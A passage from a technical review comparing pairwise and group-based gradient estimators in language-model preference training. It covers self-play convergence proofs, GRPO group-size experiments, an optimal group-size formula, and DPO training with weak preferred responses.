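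The researchers did not measure gradient variance. The final win rates also do not show how many pairs each method needed to reach a given quality, so they cannot establish data efficiency.

### How noise enters a convergence theorem

Tiapkin and colleagues proved how quickly self-play with the pairwise gradient approaches the equilibrium of the preference game. They measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by its exploitability: how far the best possible opponent can push its payoff below the even result of ½. The proof assumes that

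- the policy changes smoothly with its parameters, at a rate of at most k
- the gradient of the payoff changes at a rate of at most L
- the squared length of the gradient is at least 2h times the exploitability, so training cannot stall far from equilibrium
- the penalty is strong enough, with τh ≥ k².

With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), every step multiplies the exploitability by at most 1 − h/(4L). The distance from equilibrium therefore shrinks exponentially, down to a limit that depends on how well the policy class can represent the solution.

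With sampled gradients, the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, and the batch has to grow in proportion to t. A growing batch is usually unnecessary when the objective is fixed, because progress per step is proportional to the step size while the harm from noise is proportional to its square, so smaller steps are enough to suppress the noise. In self-play, the opponent moves with the policy, so the best reply changes at every step. This adds a harm proportional to the step size. Smaller steps then reduce progress and noise together, so only a less noisy gradient helps, which the larger batch provides.

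For a single prompt and one logit per response, reaching an exploitability of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because batches grow with t, the total number of comparisons is on the order of 1/ε². Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps and a hundred times as many comparisons. With many prompts and a more general policy, the guarantee weakens to 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ comparisons.

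If noise dominates the error, an estimate with half the variance could use batches half as large at every step. The second gradient would then save a constant fraction of the comparisons without changing how the total grows with accuracy. The theorem does not give that fraction, because it bounds the noise using the clipping threshold on the pair weight, divided by the batch size. A non-contrastive estimate with bounded noise could satisfy the same kind of assumption.

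Tiapkin and colleagues could not tell whether the lower limit on τ is a real requirement or a product of the proof, although self-play progressed unevenly in small games when τ was low. Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty that keeps the policy close to a slowly updated copy of itself. This removes the limit on τ, and the number of samples required stays of the same order. In an artificial preference game with 25 random seeds, Nash Prox did better than Online IPO, online DPO, EGPO and Nash-MD.

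They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a 2-billion-parameter judge and evaluated the results with a 27-billion-parameter one. Nash Prox won 56.3 per cent of comparisons against Online IPO and 53.4 per cent against online DPO. Online DPO won 52.8 per cent against Online IPO (99.9 per cent confidence interval ±1.7 points). Calandriello and colleagues found the opposite order for these two, so neither experiment establishes which contrastive loss is better in general.

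All three trained methods are contrastive, as were the baselines in the CoPG experiments. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD because they estimated that the available code would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mostly to sample from the mixture of two models. Self-play without a mixture avoids this sampling, so a non-contrastive baseline would have been feasible.

### Two responses or sixteen?

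Evidence about pairs also comes from tasks with right-or-wrong answers, but it addresses a different question. GRPO is a contrastive update with either two responses or sixteen, so comparing the two group sizes shows how many responses to contrast at a time, but not whether the gradient should pass through both members of a pair.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, trained three Qwen-based models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They made ten passes through about 7,500 problems, generating either two or sixteen responses per problem on each pass. Pairs used 150,000 responses and groups of sixteen used 1.2 million. In their summary, pairs retained 98.1 per cent of the larger groups' performance with 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time.

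The 98.1 per cent includes what the models could already do before training. Average single-attempt accuracy across the five model-and-dataset combinations and five benchmarks was 22.4 per cent before training, 38.3 per cent after training on pairs and 39.4 per cent after training on groups of sixteen. Pairs therefore produced 94 per cent of the improvement that groups of sixteen did. This share ranged from 85 per cent for a distilled DeepSeek model to slightly over 100 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset. Wu, Ma and colleagues also found that pairs worked well for geometry problems with images and for writing code.

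The runs differed in more than group size. Each batch held 512 responses, drawn from 256 problems in the pair runs and from 32 in the runs with groups of sixteen. The pair runs therefore made about 290 updates instead of 2,340, and the researchers raised their learning rate eightfold to compensate. The main comparison has no run with groups of sixteen that stops after the same 150,000 responses and has its own tuned learning rate. Without one, it is unclear how much of the saving comes from pairs and how much from larger steps or from stopping before returns diminish.

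Larger steps are probably part of the explanation, based on Gong and colleagues' measurements of gradient noise. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model and the collection that supplied one of the two training sets. With 512 responses per batch, their numbers imply that pairs give a gradient with 77 per cent more error than groups of sixteen, at least for the simpler leave-one-out estimator. The pair run also took an eighth as many steps, each eight times as long, so with plain gradient steps its accumulated noise would have had about 14 times the variance. Yet it achieved 94 per cent of the improvement, so noise was probably not the main limit on that run. If so, reducing the noise with a second gradient would save less data than the variance ratio implies.

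Wu, Ma and colleagues instead attribute the low variance to the contrast between right and wrong answers. They prove that subtracting a wrong answer's score from a right answer's lowers the variance if the two scores are correlated strongly enough. For scores of equal variance, the correlation must be at least ½, and they do not report measuring it. But subtracting also increases the signal. At a success rate of one half, the average scores of right and wrong answers are equal and opposite, so subtracting doubles the mean. This would halve the noise-to-signal ratio (variance over squared mean) even if the scores were uncorrelated.

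*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes a fourfold speed-up to generating an eighth as many responses, with generation taking 60 per cent of training time. Generating fewer responses would by itself make training only 2.1 times as fast. The larger gain was possible because the pair runs also trained on an eighth as many responses, which reduced the backward passes.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports a less favourable result for pairs. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training with groups of four gave higher accuracy than training with pairs, while groups of eight added little. With pairs, the training objective fluctuated most and the policy moved further from the reference. With DAPO, a GRPO variant, pairs did poorly when Lian removed the KL penalty,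 and the gradients became much larger.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Wu, Ma and colleagues added problems to the batch when they reduced the group size. Lian says larger groups require more computation at every step, which suggests that the number of problems stayed the same and the pair runs learned from fewer responses per step. In that case, the instability would come from the small batch as well as the small group.

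### Pairs that teach nothing

Under right-or-wrong rewards, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes no gradient, as Truong and colleagues' formula implies. If the model succeeds with probability p, the share of groups of size G that contain no contrast is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
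| 30% | 58% | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The table's figures are the same for success rates of 70, 90 and 99 per cent as for 30, 10 and 1 per cent, so problems that are too easy waste as many pairs as problems that are too hard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends pairs mainly for success rates between 30 and 70 per cent.

Pairs without a contrast don't bias the leave-one-out gradient, but they make it noisier because the whole signal comes from the few pairs that have one.

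Suppose that a model answers a problem sixteen times at a success rate of 10 per cent. If the answers are split into eight pairs, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one pair contains a contrast, meaning one right answer and one wrong. Keeping all sixteen in one group raises the chance of a contrast only to 81 per cent, but it gives a better estimate because every right answer is compared with every wrong one. The group yields about 22 contrasts on average, out of 120 possible pairs, while the eight separate pairs yield 1.4. The 22 contrasts share the same few successes, so they carry much less information than 22 independent ones would.

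Wu, Ma and colleagues make a related argument about hard problems. Eight visits to a problem with two attempts each are as likely to produce a correct answer as one visit with sixteen attempts, and more likely if the model improves between visits. This assumes the same total number of attempts, whereas their main experiment gave pairs only an eighth as many.

At a success rate of 10 per cent, a system that replaces empty pairs must draw an average of 5.6 pairs, or 11 responses, to find one with a contrast. In longer runs on MATH, Wu, Ma and colleagues found that training with resampled pairs reached higher scores in less time than training with ordinary groups of sixteen. Lian found that resampling groups of eight added more than 25 per cent to the time per step without improving accuracy. These results fit the table, because groups of eight are rarely empty except on very hard or very easy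 problems, so there is less to gain from replacing empty ones.

Preference comparisons mostly avoid the problem because ties are rare. A person who has to choose between two different summaries always picks one, and a preference model rarely gives a probability of exactly one half. We can therefore infer little about pairs of summaries or chatbot answers from evidence that pairs fail on hard mathematics problems.

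### The best group size

With a fixed number of responses N per update, there is room for N/G prompts, and the three-term formula given earlier puts the gradient's error at

(1/N)[c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1)].

The first term grows with G because there are fewer prompts, and the last shrinks because the baseline improves. Setting the derivative to zero gives Gong and colleagues' rule for the best group size:

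G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

Their measured ratios give the results below, where each error is relative to the lowest possible one for the same number of responses.

| Task | Best group size | Error with pairs | Error with groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 3.6 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 6.3 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Prime factorisation | 7.4 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| GSM8K | 18.1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
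| DAPO-Math-17k | 23.5 | 1.78 | 1.01 |

The error is inversely proportional to N, so the third column also gives the factor by which pairs increase the number of responses needed. The increase ranges from 20 per cent in base conversion to 78 per cent on DAPO-Math-17k. Pairs beat groups of sixteen only in base conversion, where seeing many different problems is more useful.

The best group size changes during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimated it at steps 0, 25 and 50 and every 50 steps after that, using separate pilot samples. Because c₁ is small, underestimating it slightly can lead to an enormous group size, so their method adds a penalty for uncertainty. In tests of gradient accuracy, this version had a lower average excess error than two simpler estimators in 27 of 30 settings.

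In training, the adaptive method generally had the highest test accuracy on GSM8K and the synthetic tasks, averaged over five seeds. Gong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO-Math-17k and tested it on ten mathematics benchmarks:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, % | 40.8 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 45.1 |

The adaptive run scored highest, by 0.7 points, but took 7 to 10 per cent more training time. Groups of 32 scored about 3 points lower than groups of either 16 or 64, a dip that a smooth trade-off would not produce. Differences between individual runs may therefore be larger than the adaptive method's lead. The published results for this model do not include pairs.

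The formula covers the leave-one-out gradient and ignores clipping, optimisers such as Adam, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It also uses the same number of responses for every prompt. Gong and colleagues suggest that varying the number could work better, since the model learns little from further attempts at a problem it almost always solves.

### When the preferred response is not worth copying

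With a fixed dataset, the second gradient can determine whether training helps at all. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 7 and variance 1, and training can change only the mean. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the mean is then its quality minus 7. If the dataset contains preferred responses of quality 5 and rejected ones of quality 3, raising the probability of only the preferred responses gives a gradient of 5 − 7 = −2, which makes the policy worse. The contrastive gradient is (5 − 7) − (3 − 7) = +2, which improves it. More data of the same kind would not fix the preferred-only update, because its direction is wrong on average.

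*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs in which even the preferred responses came from small models. With preferred responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data relied on much stronger models. With preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model scored lower on it than the model being trained.

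That gain probably came from the difference between the two responses, since imitation alone would be unlikely to produce it. Here the second gradient reduces the quality of data needed more than the quantity, because a developer can use lower-quality responses as long as one in each pair is reliably better.

The second gradient mattered much less in the GRPO experiment by Deng, Ren and colleagues, which is the closest comparison on fresh samples. Positive weights alone gave most of the improvement there. The preferred answers were worth copying because a checker had confirmed that they were right.
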